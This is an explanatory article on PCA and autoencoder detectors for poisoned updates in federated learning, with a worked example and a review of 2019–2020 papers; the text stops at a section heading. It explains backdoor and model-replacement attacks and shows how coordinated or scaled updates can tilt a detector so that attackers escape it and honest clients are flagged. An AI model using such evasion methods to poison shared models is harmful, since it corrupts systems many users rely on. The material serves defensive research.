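# PCA and autoencoder reconstruction error for detecting poisoned updates in federated learning

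## How a client can poison a federated model, and how PCA and autoencoders score its update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phone users or hospitals. Each owner's device, called the client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which averages the copies into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* for cases like phone keyboards, where the text people type is useful for training but too private to upload.

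The server never sees the clients' training data, so it cannot check it. A client can poison the model, damaging it for everyone, by training on corrupted examples or making up the update it sends. Some defences treat poisoning as an anomaly detection problem. The server scores how unusual each client's update looks and leaves the unusual ones out of the average. Principal component analysis (PCA) and the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, are two closely related ways to compute this score. Both need a set of updates from which to learn what honest updates look like, and both fail to detect harmful updates that resemble honest ones.

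### One round of federated averaging

At the start of round $t$ the server holds a model with parameters $w_t$, a long list of numbers. It picks a random set $S_t$ of clients and sends them $w_t$. Client $i$, which has $n_i$ training examples, runs stochastic gradient descent: it takes a small batch of examples, shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch, and repeats this for one or more passes over its data. It ends with its own parameters $w_{t+1}^i$ and returns them. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

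$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{i\in S_t}\frac{n_i}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{i},\qquad n=\sum_{i\in S_t}n_i$$

Write $\Delta_i = w_{t+1}^i - w_t$ for the client's update, the change it made to the model. Since the weights $n_i/n$ add up to one, the same step reads

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\sum_{i\in S_t}\frac{n_i}{n}\,\Delta_i$$

The server can read every number in $\Delta_i$, but it has no examples to check the update against. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) that existing frameworks do not verify that a client trained correctly.

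### When the server cannot see the updates either

An update reveals something about the data used to compute it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a next-word prediction model. In common designs, each vocabulary word has at least one parameter that changes only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries of the update show which words the user recently typed.

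Their remedy, secure aggregation, lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else. In its simplest version every pair of clients $u$ and $v$ agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts, so that $p_{u,v}=-p_{v,u}$. Client $u$ sends

$$y_u = x_u+\sum_{v}p_{u,v} \pmod R$$

where $x_u$ is its private vector and $R$ is a fixed modulus. Each $y_u$ on its own looks like random noise. When the server adds them all up, the masks cancel and the true sum remains. The full protocol adds further layers so that the sum survives when up to a third of the phones drop out midway.

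Secure aggregation prevents a detector from checking updates client by client. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted in 2018 that it makes their attack easier, because the server can no longer spot an anomalous update or trace it to a sender. *Giskard* (2026) still describes robust aggregation and privacy as fundamentally in tension, since robustness requires comparing individual contributions and privacy mechanisms are designed to hide them.

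Inspecting updates therefore requires an addition to the protocol. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts clients into random subgroups whose membership neither the clients nor the server can predict, and reveals only the high-order bits of each subgroup's sum. If the attackers have inflated their updates, a subgroup with more attackers than the others will have a noticeably larger sum. The server then drops the whole subgroup, including its honest members. Other protocols check a property of each hidden update. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists three (ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL) that use zero-knowledge proofs or integrity checks to enforce a bound, for example on an update's length. *FORTA* (2025) describes methods that measure distances between masked updates, and *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes one, PEAR, that computes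 similarity scores under encryption. These checks are much simpler than fitting an autoencoder. In their basic form, the PCA and autoencoder detectors assume that the server can read every update unmasked, so a deployment that uses them gives up this layer of privacy.

### The attacks, and the mark each leaves on an update

Label flipping needs the least skill. The malicious client picks a source class and a target class, relabels all its source examples as the target, then trains as instructed. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested the attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, with airplane and bird as one pair of classes. They found that it lowered the model's accuracy on the source class even when few clients were malicious.

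The mark is easiest to see in the last layer, which has one output node per class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one gradient step on a single image changes the weights $a_c$ of the node for class $c$ by

$$\delta a_c=\eta\,(y_c-p_c)\,h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $h$ is the vector of signals from the layer before, $p_c$ is the probability the model currently gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. Suppose the model gives an airplane picture a probability of 0.9 for airplane and 0.05 for bird. An honest client moves the airplane weights by $+0.1\,\eta h$. A client that has relabelled the picture moves them by $-0.9\,\eta h$, nine times as far and in the opposite direction, and moves the bird weights by $+0.95\,\eta h$. The rest of the network changes in less legible ways. This makes it reasonable for Tolpegin and colleagues to examine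 only the parameters attached to the suspected source class's output node. When the server does not know the source class, it has to repeat the analysis for every class.

A backdoor attack makes the model err on inputs of the attacker's choosing while it works normally on the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had an image classifier label cars with certain features, such as a racing stripe, as birds. If the attacker just mixes such examples into its training data, the average over many honest clients mostly washes the backdoor out. So they scaled the update up instead. Say the attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and wants the server to adopt it outright. Near the end of training the honest updates are small and largely cancel, and the attacker can send

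$$\Delta_i=\frac{n}{n_i}\,(w^*-w_t)$$

The server multiplies this by $n_i/n$, which brings the global model close to $w^*$. With 100 equally weighted clients in the round, the scaling factor is 100. In the 2018 experiments, a single attacker in a single round achieved 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. On word prediction with 80,000 participants, 8 attackers who used model replacement did as well as 400 who only poisoned their data. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a later survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), also found that manipulating updates directly often does more harm than manipulating data. The scaled update is recognizable by its length unless the attacker takes steps to shrink it.

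The terms "backdoor" and "label flipping" overlap in practice. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) uses "backdoor" for an attack that makes the model classify images of the digit 7 as 5. This attack has the same aim as label flipping, but the client also scales up its update.

Untargeted attacks, which many papers call Byzantine, aim to lower overall accuracy. Two simple ones serve as standard tests. In sign flipping, the client computes its honest update $\Delta_i$ and sends $-\Delta_i$. If all honest updates were equal to $\Delta$ and clients with a fraction $f$ of the total weight flipped theirs, the average would be $(1-2f)\Delta$. Attackers with 30% of the weight would shorten each step to 40% of its length, and attackers with 50% would stop training. *FREPD* (Gu, He and colleagues, 2021) also multiplies the flipped update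 by four, which changes the average to $(1-5f)\Delta$, so a fifth of the weight is enough to stop training. A plain sign-flipped update is exactly as long as the honest one, so a limit on length lets it through.

Additive noise is a cruder attack in which the client adds a random Gaussian number to every parameter. Gu and colleagues used a standard deviation of 20 in their experiments. The convolutional network that McMahan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, so noise of that strength would have a length of about 25,800 in a model of that size. Almost any detector will catch it, so high scores against additive noise are weak evidence that a method works.

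Li and colleagues argue that an attacker has to make large changes to its update to affect the average, and that changes this large expose the attacker. This is plausible for attacks on overall accuracy but less convincing for a backdoor, which has to change the model's behaviour on only a few inputs.

### Honest clients that differ from each other

How well any anomaly score works depends on how much honest updates vary. Client datasets are IID (independent and identically distributed) when they are effectively random draws from one common pool, and non-IID otherwise. With IID data, the expected training loss on any client's data equals the loss on all the data together, and honest updates scatter around a common direction.

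McMahan and colleagues built an IID and a non-IID test case from the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For the IID version, they shuffled the images and gave 600 to each of 100 clients. For the non-IID version, they sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300, and gave each client two shards, so most clients had only two digits. They called this split pathological, and Li and colleagues use it too.

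Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish natural skew in clients' labels (hospitals that treat different diseases), features (city and countryside photographs), and quantity of data. They warn that anomaly detectors may struggle to tell such variation from an attack. For example, a client whose data contains only the digits 3 and 8 sends an unusual update even when it is honest.

*STAR-FL* (2026) applies PCA to last-layer updates and finds the poisoned ones more uniform than the honest ones, which vary widely. Clients that pursue the same goal produce similar updates. A rule that flags the updates farthest from the rest can therefore single out honest clients with unusual data and miss the attackers.

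### Principal component analysis

Suppose the server has $m$ updates, each a vector $x_i$ with $d$ entries. PCA looks for the few directions along which they differ most. First subtract the mean $\mu=\frac1m\sum_i x_i$ from every update, so that only differences between updates remain. Then form the covariance matrix

$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^{\top}$$

whose entries record how pairs of parameters vary together. The variance of the updates along a direction $v$ of length one is $v^\top S v$. Maximising this under the condition that $v$ keeps length one gives the equation $Sv=\lambda v$, so the best direction is an eigenvector of $S$, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Order the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, largest first. The leading $k$ of them, $v_1,\dots,v_k$, are the principal components that PCA keeps.

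Each update now has $k$ coordinates, $z_{ij}=v_j^\top(x_i-\mu)$. With $k=2$ the server can draw every client as a point on a page. The projection score is the distance from the mean in this reduced space:

$$s_i=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k}z_{ij}^2}$$

Going back the other way, the best reconstruction of the update from its $k$ coordinates is $\hat x_i=\mu+\sum_{j\le k}z_{ij}v_j$, and the reconstruction error is the squared distance between the update and that reconstruction:

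$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat x_i\rVert^2=\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2-s_i^2$$

The second equality is Pythagoras' theorem. An update's squared distance from the mean splits into a part along the leading components, which the projection score measures, and a part at right angles to them, which the reconstruction error measures.

The two scores can rank the same clients in opposite order. Suppose each update has two parameters, the mean is zero, and the only component is $v_1=(0.6,\,0.8)$. The update $(4,3)$ has the coordinate $0.6\cdot4+0.8\cdot3=4.8$, so its projection score is 4.8 and its reconstruction error is $25-23.04=1.96$. The update $(4,-3)$ has the same length, but its projection score is 0 and its reconstruction error is 25. An attacker can therefore keep the reconstruction error at zero with an update of any size along $v_1$, or keep the projection score at zero with one at right angles to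 $v_1$. Which score a poisoned update raises depends largely on whether the PCA was fitted on similar updates.

Tolpegin and colleagues divide each parameter by its standard deviation before they run PCA, which stops a few highly variable parameters from dominating but also magnifies parameters that hardly vary. The number of components has to stay well below the number of updates. After centring, $m$ updates span at most $m-1$ directions, so a fit with $m-1$ components reconstructs every update perfectly, including the poisoned ones.

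### Autoencoders

An autoencoder does the same job without the restriction to straight directions. An encoder network $f$ maps the input to a short vector $z$, a decoder network $g$ maps $z$ back to full length, and training adjusts both to minimise

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert x_i-g(f(x_i))\rVert^2$$

If $f$ and $g$ are linear, the autoencoder has no advantage over PCA. On centred data the network computes $BAx$, where $A$ compresses $x$ to $k$ numbers and $B$ expands them again. No such product has a smaller squared error than projection onto the leading $k$ principal components. The trained network finds the same subspace, and hence the same reconstruction errors. It does not necessarily find the individual components, since replacing $A$ with $CA$ and $B$ with $BC^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $C$, leaves the output unchanged. With nonlinear layers the network can fit a curved surface,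 which helps if honest updates lie on one.

The server trains the autoencoder on updates it assumes are normal, passes each new update through it, and flags those whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Poisoned updates should have higher error because the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct only updates like those in its training data. *FedNIA* (2025) applies the same steps to the internal activations of client models instead of their parameters.

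Several of the detectors use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over short vectors, usually a Gaussian with a mean and a variance for each entry, and the decoder works from a random draw. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data, which Gu and colleagues write as

$$\log p(x)\;\ge\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big]$$

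The second term rewards accurate reconstruction. If the decoder's output distribution is a Gaussian of fixed width, this term equals the negative squared error up to a scale factor and an additive constant. The first term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed reference $p(z)$, normally a standard Gaussian. The penalty keeps the network from mapping each training example to its own isolated region of the compressed space, which is a real risk when the training set is a few hundred updates.

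A conditional VAE (CVAE) gives the encoder and decoder an extra label $c$ as input, and the bound becomes one on $\log p(x\mid c)$:

$$\log p(x\mid c)\;\ge\;-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,c)\,\Vert\,p(z\mid c)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,c)}\big[\log p(x\mid z,c)\big]$$

The label might be the training round number, for instance. Honest updates tend to shrink as the model converges, so an update that is ordinary in round 3 can be suspicious in round 300.

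### Cutting updates down to size

An autoencoder cannot realistically take a whole update as input. The VAE of Li and colleagues has two hidden layers of 500 units in both the encoder and the decoder, and a compressed vector of 100 numbers. If it were connected directly to an update with 1,663,370 entries, its first layer would need about 832 million weights, and its output layer would need about as many again. The server would have to learn all of these weights from the updates it has collected. PCA needs less computation, because its components can be calculated from an $m\times m$ table of inner products between updates, but it also has far more parameters than examples to learn from.

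Li and colleagues therefore feed their VAE a surrogate vector, a random sample of the update's entries, and Gu and colleagues do the same. Li and colleagues concede that random sampling may not give the best representation but defend it as highly efficient. It suits attacks that change the whole update, like sign flipping or noise, since any sample of a flipped update is also flipped, but it suits label flipping less well. In the digit classifier of McMahan and colleagues, the output node for one class has 513 parameters (512 weights and a bias), and a 1% random sample of the whole model would contain about five of them. Tolpegin and colleagues and *STAR-FL* instead choose the part of the update where they expect the attack to show. This keeps the signal of the expected attack but misses attacks that show up elsewhere.

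### Counting hits and false alarms

Once the server has scores and a threshold, each client falls into one of four groups: malicious and flagged (true positives, TP), honest but flagged (false positives, FP), malicious but accepted (false negatives, FN), and honest and accepted (true negatives, TN). The usual measures follow:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

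$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}$$

Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious clients that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into a single figure that is high only when both are high. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that the server wrongly excludes. With non-IID data, excluding honest clients does more harm than slightly slowing training, because those clients may hold most of the examples of some class.

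Precision and F1 also depend on the number of attackers. A detector might catch 90% of malicious clients and wrongly flag 10% of honest ones. If 10 of 100 clients are attackers, it flags 9 malicious and 9 honest clients, for a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.64. If 30 are attackers, the same detector flags 27 malicious and 7 honest clients, and F1 rises to 0.84. Li and colleagues test with 20 to 50 attackers per 100 clients, while Tolpegin and colleagues test their defence with 2% to 20%, so figures from such papers cannot be compared directly. "Recall" in this literature also does not always refer to clients. Tolpegin and colleagues use it for the share of test images of a given class that the finished model classifies correctly, which measures the harm an attack does rather than how well it is detected.

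## What happens when the detector is fitted to poisoned updates: a worked example

A server without access to its clients' data cannot identify honest updates with certainty. It could fit the detector to every update it receives, relying on the honest majority to dominate the fit. Whether this works depends on how many attackers there are, how far their updates lie from the honest ones, and which score the server uses. A three-parameter model, with PCA keeping one component, is enough to show this.

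### Two attackers among six clients

Four honest clients send the updates $(-2,0,0)$, $(-1,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$ and $(2,0,0)$. Two attackers both send $(0,4,0)$.

Suppose first that the server knows which four clients are honest and fits PCA to their updates alone. These updates have mean zero and vary only along the first axis, so that axis is the principal component. PCA reconstructs the honest updates perfectly but reconstructs each attacker's update as $(0,0,0)$, with an error of $4^2=16$. Li and colleagues set the threshold in each round at the mean of all the reconstruction errors, which would reject only the two attackers here.

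Now fit PCA to all six updates. The mean moves to $(0,\tfrac43,0)$, and the variances along the first two axes are

$$\frac{4+1+1+4}{6}=1.67,\qquad \frac{4\cdot(\tfrac43)^2+2\cdot(\tfrac83)^2}{6}=3.56$$

The second axis now has the larger variance, so it becomes the principal component. The reconstruction keeps each update's second coordinate and sets the first to zero. The attackers' error falls to 0, and the honest errors become 4, 1, 1 and 4. The mean error is 1.67, so the server rejects the honest clients at $-2$ and $2$ and keeps both attackers.

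This is worse than having no detector. The honest updates average to zero. Without the filter, all six updates average to $(0,\,1.33,\,0)$. With the filter, the average is $(0,2,0)$, so the attack shifts the average 50% further.

Statisticians call these two failures masking and swamping. In *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017) define masking as outliers distorting a fit so much that they no longer stand out from it, and swamping as the distorted fit making good data points look like outliers. Their simplest example is five measurements of a length near 6.3, one of them misrecorded as 63.1. The bad value raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation to 25.41, so it lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, below a common cutoff of 2.5. They also describe spectra of 180 archaeological glass vessels, measured at 750 wavelengths. A robust version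 of PCA exposed a substantial number of outliers, but ordinary PCA did not, because the outliers had tilted its components toward themselves.

### Why the other score succeeds

The projection score gives the opposite result on the same six updates. Measured from the new mean along the second axis, the squared score is $(\tfrac83)^2=7.11$ for each attacker and $(\tfrac43)^2=1.78$ for each honest client. A threshold at the mean score, 3.56, flags exactly the two attackers. The projection score works here because of the same contamination that made the reconstruction error fail. It would have failed with the clean fit, where the attackers scored 0 because they didn't vary along the first axis.

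The projection score can also fail on contaminated data. If a single attacker at $(0,2,0)$ replaces the two attackers and PCA is fitted to all five updates, the variance is 2 along the first axis and 0.64 along the second, so the principal component still lies along the first axis. The attacker is easy to find by its reconstruction error, which is 2.56 against 0.16 for each honest client, but its projection score is 0, the lowest of the five.

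| PCA fitted to | Component | Reconstruction error: attacker / honest | Squared projection score: attacker / honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four honest updates (attackers at 4) | first axis | 16 / 0 | 0 / 4, 1, 1, 4 |
| all six (two attackers at 4) | second axis | 0 / 4, 1, 1, 4 | 7.11 / 1.78 |
| all five (one attacker at 2) | first axis | 2.56 / 0.16 | 0 / 4, 1, 1, 4 |

Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the two quantities against each other, calling them orthogonal distance and score distance, but they compute both from a robust fit. With an ordinary fit, rejecting every client above the mean on either quantity would catch the attackers in all three rows. It would also reject the honest clients at $-2$ and $2$ every time, and in non-IID training these are the clients with the most unusual data.

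### When the component turns

The switch between the two cases follows from a formula for the covariance of a mixed population. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, derive it for a related problem, removing poisoned images from an ordinary, centrally held training set. Let a share $f$ of the updates be malicious, let $\Sigma_H$ and $\Sigma_A$ be the covariances of the honest and malicious updates, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two groups' means. The overall mean lies $f\Delta$ from the honest mean and $(1-f)\Delta$ from the malicious one. The gap between the groups therefore contributes $(1-f)f^2+f(1-f)^2=f(1-f)$ times $\Delta\Delta^\top$, and the total is

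$$\Sigma=(1-f)\,\Sigma_H+f\,\Sigma_A+f(1-f)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}$$

If all the attackers send the same update, $\Sigma_A=0$. Write $\sigma^2$ for the honest variance along the main honest direction and $\delta$ for the length of $\Delta$. Suppose that $\Delta$ is at right angles to that direction and that honest updates do not vary along it. Then the variance is $(1-f)\sigma^2$ along the main honest direction and $f(1-f)\delta^2$ along $\Delta$. The factor $1-f$ cancels, and the component turns toward the attackers when

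$$f\delta^2>\sigma^2$$

In the example, $\sigma^2=\tfrac{10}{4}=2.5$. Two attackers out of six at distance 4 give $f\delta^2=\tfrac13\cdot16=5.33$, which exceeds $\sigma^2$, so the component turns toward $\Delta$. With one attacker out of five at distance 2, the component doesn't turn, because $f\delta^2=\tfrac15\cdot4=0.8$ is below $\sigma^2$. If the honest updates also have variance $\tau^2$ along $\Delta$, uncorrelated with their variation in other directions, the condition is easier to meet and becomes $f\delta^2>\sigma^2-\tau^2$. If $\Delta$ is not orthogonal to the main honest direction, the component tilts gradually instead of jumping.

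The displacement enters squared, and *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) also notes that outliers pull the fitted subspace toward themselves quadratically. To turn the component, attackers need a displacement of more than $2.24\sigma$ if they make up 20% of the clients, $4.47\sigma$ if they make up 5%, and $10\sigma$ if they make up 1%. They shift the average by only $f\delta$. For the same shift, a few attackers with large updates therefore turn the component more easily than many attackers with small ones.

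Model replacement, where a backdoor attacker scales up its update, is an extreme case. With 100 equally weighted clients, the scaling factor is 100. If the backdoored model lies at distance $d$ from the current one and the honest updates average roughly zero, then $\delta\approx100d$ and $f\delta^2\approx100d^2$. The component aligns with the attacker's update unless $\sigma$ is more than about $10d$. A PCA fitted to that round could then give almost no reconstruction error to an update that a simple length check would catch.

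Attackers can turn the component with any share of the clients, however small, if the length of their updates is unlimited. Some other detectors can be poisoned only by attackers with a minimum share. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, reports a 2010 analysis by Kloft and Laskov of a detector that scores each point by its distance from the centre of the normal data. In their setting, an attacker who controls too small a share of the training data fails however long the attack continues. A server using PCA can set a similar minimum by limiting the length of updates before fitting PCA. If no attacker's update can be more than $3\sigma$ from the honest mean, attackers need more than a ninth of the clients to turn the component.

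### More components and real data

Detectors usually keep more than one component, which makes them more likely to keep the attackers' direction. Under the same assumptions, a detector that keeps $k$ components includes that direction whenever $f\delta^2$ exceeds the $k$-th largest honest variance. In the five-client case, a second component would be the second axis, and every reconstruction error would drop to zero, so the errors could not single out the attacker. The squared projection scores could not either, because the attacker's score would rise from 0 to 2.56 while the honest clients at $-2$ and $2$ would score 4.16.

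Extra components can still help the projection score when the poison direction ranks just after the main honest direction. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that the leading direction alone did not always separate poisoned training examples from clean ones, and scored examples on several directions together, ten in its experiments.

The image experiments of Tran and colleagues appear to show the same turn in real data. They passed all the training images with a given label through the network and ran the decomposition on the activations from one of its later layers. For clean cat images, the three largest singular values, which measure the spread along the leading directions, were 1,017, 892 and 878. After they added poisoned car images labelled as cats, the values became 1,884, 1,031 and 914. The new second and third values are close to the old first and second, as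 expected if the poison had become the leading direction and moved the honest directions down one place.

Their filter removes the images with the highest squared projection scores, and it often worked better with more poison. In one backdoor aimed at the bird class, it missed 57 poisoned images when there were 250 and only 7 when there were 500. They prove that the filter can separate poisoned images from clean ones almost completely when $f\delta^2\ge6\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ now bounds the variance of both groups in every direction. Below that level, the component may already have turned toward the poison, but the theorem does not guarantee that the scores separate the groups.

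Tolpegin and colleagues also fitted PCA to honest and malicious updates together, and the two separated clearly when 2% to 20% of clients were malicious. They plotted the projected updates, so the separation shows only if the attackers' direction is among the components. Two conditions made that more likely. They used only the source class's parameters, which makes the attackers' displacement large relative to the other variation, and the clients' data was IID, which keeps honest variation small. With more varied clients, the same attack could fall below the turning point and disappear from the plot.

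The projection score also works only if most clients are honest. Once the component has turned toward the attack direction, the squared score in the simplified setting is $(1-f)^2\delta^2$ for attackers and $f^2\delta^2$ for honest clients. These scores are equal when half the clients are malicious. If more than half are malicious, the honest clients look more anomalous than the attackers.

### What carries over to autoencoders

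The example applies unchanged to a linear autoencoder, whose errors match PCA's. Nonlinear autoencoders have the same problem. Training minimises the total reconstruction error over all the updates, so when a large group of attackers sends identical updates, learning to reconstruct that single point greatly reduces the total.

The turning condition does not carry over to a nonlinear autoencoder. PCA with one component can fit only one of the two axes, but a nonlinear network can fit both. It could compress each update to one number and decode that number along a curve that follows the first axis through the honest updates and then bends to $(0,4,0)$, so all six errors would be zero. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) describes the limiting case, in which a network that learns to copy its input cannot detect anomalies at all. It also states that training on all the available data assumes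 outliers are a negligible part of it.

A network with limited capacity cannot reconstruct every update well, and it may reconstruct the attackers' updates better than the honest ones. If the network starts by reconstructing every update as roughly zero, the two attackers in the six-client example account for 32 of the 42 units of squared error. Early training would tend to fit their updates first, so stopping early would make detection worse. In the five-client example, the attacker accounts for only 4 of the 14 units, so stopping early should help. The penalty in a VAE may not solve the problem either, because the more updates lie far from the rest, the more the network can reduce reconstruction error by accepting a larger penalty.

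*Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* (Wang, Hayase et al., 2022) reports a similar reversal in the federated classifier itself. With 3% of clients malicious, the classifier reached 99% accuracy on its main task while the backdoor worked at most 1% of the time, so stopping early was a good defence. With 25% malicious, it learned the backdoor first. These percentages do not transfer to a detector, which is a different network with a different task, but whether early stopping works for a detector could also depend on the attackers' share.

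Most experiments on autoencoders with contaminated training data come from outside federated learning. *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders* (2019) found standard autoencoder detectors very sensitive to even slight contamination, because they may learn to reconstruct the anomalies too. The damage depends on the detector's design. *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data* (2019) found that contamination can worsen detection, but on one set of cell videos, a model that trained its encoder and image generator jointly lost no accuracy, while an earlier detector, f-AnoGAN, became less accurate.

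Federated attacks are a harder test in two ways. One is the amount of contamination. *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023) measures pollution as the number of mislabelled anomalies divided by the number of normal examples, and illustrates the measure with a level of 5%. Li and colleagues' tests, with 20 to 50 attackers per 100 clients, would correspond to 25% to 100% if the server trained its detector on those same updates. (They avoided this by training on clean updates from a public dataset.)

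Attackers can also coordinate. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) acknowledges that, after training on contaminated data, an example's final error may not reveal whether it is an anomaly, so it uses how each example behaves during training. It finds most anomalies in sparse regions of the space of these behaviors. This suits anomalies that are rare and unlike one another, but attackers who all send nearly the same update would form a dense cluster. With non-IID data, the sparse regions might hold honest clients instead.

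## 2019 to 2020: autoencoders trained on clean reference updates

A server can avoid fitting its detector to poisoned updates by training it in advance on a clean reference, meaning data or updates known to be free of poisoning. Five researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the Chinese bank WeBank tried this in two papers, four months apart. The first did not specify where the clean updates would come from, but in the second the server produces them from public data.

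### The 2019 detector

Earlier defences mostly changed how the server combines updates, without identifying which clients were at fault. One replaces the mean of the updates with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them, which is less affected by outliers. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormal Client Behavior Detection in Federated Learning*, objected that such methods resist attackers in ways that disadvantage honest clients. They wanted to identify the abnormal clients, including honest ones with faulty hardware or software.

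Their formulas use the full weights that a client returns, not the change from the previous model. The detector uses 3,000 of these weights, picked at random from the last convolutional layer of an image classifier. That layer connects 32 channels to 32 channels through 3×3 filters, so it has 9,216 weights and the sample covers about a third of them. An autoencoder with hidden layers of 64, 32, 32 and 64 units then compresses and reconstructs the sample. It has about 389,000 weights, far fewer than an autoencoder for the full model would need, but it ignores every other layer, including the output layer, where label flipping has its clearest effect.

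### The credit score

Let $e_k$ be the reconstruction error for client $k$. The anomaly score compares it with the smallest error in the round:

$$A_k=\frac{1+e_k}{1+\min_j e_j}$$

The server then replaces the usual averaging weight $n_k/n$ with a credit score, which falls as the anomaly score rises:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{n_k A_k^{-L}}{\sum_j n_j A_j^{-L}}$$

The exponent $L$ controls how severe the penalty is, and the experiments used $L=2$. If three clients have equal amounts of data and errors of 0, 0 and 3, their anomaly scores are 1, 1 and 4. Raised to the power $-2$, these become 1, 1 and $\tfrac1{16}$. Dividing each by their sum, 2.0625, gives credit scores of about 0.485, 0.485 and 0.030. The third client's update therefore gets 3% of the weight in the average instead of 33%. With $L=1$ it would get 11%.

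Li and colleagues recommend a large $L$ when one client owns much of the data. If the third client had ten times as much data as each of the others, its update would still make up 24% of the weight in the average at $L=2$, but only 2% at $L=4$.

The minimum in the formula for $A_k$ does not affect the credit scores, because it scales every client's score by the same factor and cancels. The added 1 does affect them, because it makes the penalty depend on the units of the error. With errors of 0, 0 and 0.03, the third client would stand out just as clearly, but its credit score would be 0.320, barely below an equal share of 0.333.

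Soft weighting also limits what an attacker gains from a very large change. Suppose that the honest clients have no error and that the attacker moves its weights by a distance $s$ in a direction the autoencoder cannot reconstruct, so that its error is $s^2$. Among many clients, its pull on the average is then roughly proportional to

$$\frac{s}{(1+s^2)^{L}}$$

For $L=2$, the pull is greatest at $s\approx0.58$ and falls quickly beyond that. For any $L$ below one half, it would grow without limit as $s$ increases. None of this protects against a change that the autoencoder reconstructs well, because such a change leaves the error at zero whatever its size.

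The 2019 paper claims that training still converges because the credit scores add up to one and in effect only lower the learning rate. But the scores can also change what the server minimises. If a client with unusual data gets a low score in every round, the server minimises an average loss in which that client hardly counts, rather than the average over everyone's data.

The paper also describes a hard version, which gives zero weight to any client whose anomaly score exceeds the mean (or the median) and leaves the rest at $n_k/n$. As printed, the remaining client weights add up to less than one. Because the server averages full model parameters, it has to rescale the client weights to sum to one, or the parameters shrink every time the detector rejects a client.

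Li and colleagues expected the approach to work on masked updates too, but left that case to a longer version of the paper. It seems unlikely to work under the secure aggregation protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, because each masked vector looks like random noise and has no pattern for an autoencoder to detect. Unequal credit scores would also multiply the two halves of each mask by different factors, so the masks would no longer cancel.

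### The test on handwriting

The experiments used FEMNIST, which has 801,074 images of handwritten characters in 62 classes. Each of the 3,500 writers acted as one client, so the data was non-IID in a fairly natural way. In each round, 20 clients trained for 20 passes over their own images. Six of them (30%) behaved abnormally by flipping the sign of their weights, adding Gaussian noise to them, or running gradient ascent, which changes the model to increase its error.

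Both versions of the detector gave a more accurate global model than the geometric median and two other robust averaging rules under all three attacks. Under sign flipping, the gain over the geometric median was at least 10%. With the hard threshold, accuracy was close to that of ordinary averaging with no attackers.

Sign flipping is easy to detect in this setup, though, because the attacker reverses its full model weights. The sign flipping described earlier reverses only the update. Honest clients return weights close to those of the current global model, while an attacker returns weights close to their negative. If attackers held 30% of the averaging weight, ordinary averaging would shrink the parameters to about 40% of their size in a single round. Almost any comparison between clients should detect an attack that drastic.

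The paper reports only the finished model's accuracy, not the detector's precision or recall, so it doesn't show how many honest clients the threshold rejected. It leaves targeted poisoning, including backdoors, to the longer version.

### Were the accumulated weights clean?

The 2019 paper describes the autoencoder's training data only as weights that accumulated at the server before detection started, and doesn't state that honest clients sent them. If the weights came from earlier rounds of the same federated training, attackers could have taken part in those rounds, and the training data could include the poisoned updates it was supposed to exclude.

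Another problem is that a model's weights drift during training, so an autoencoder fitted to early rounds may reconstruct every client's later weights badly. If this drift adds 10 to every error in the three-client example, the third client's credit score rises from 0.030 to 0.236, even though its error still exceeds the others by the same amount.

### A reference made from public data

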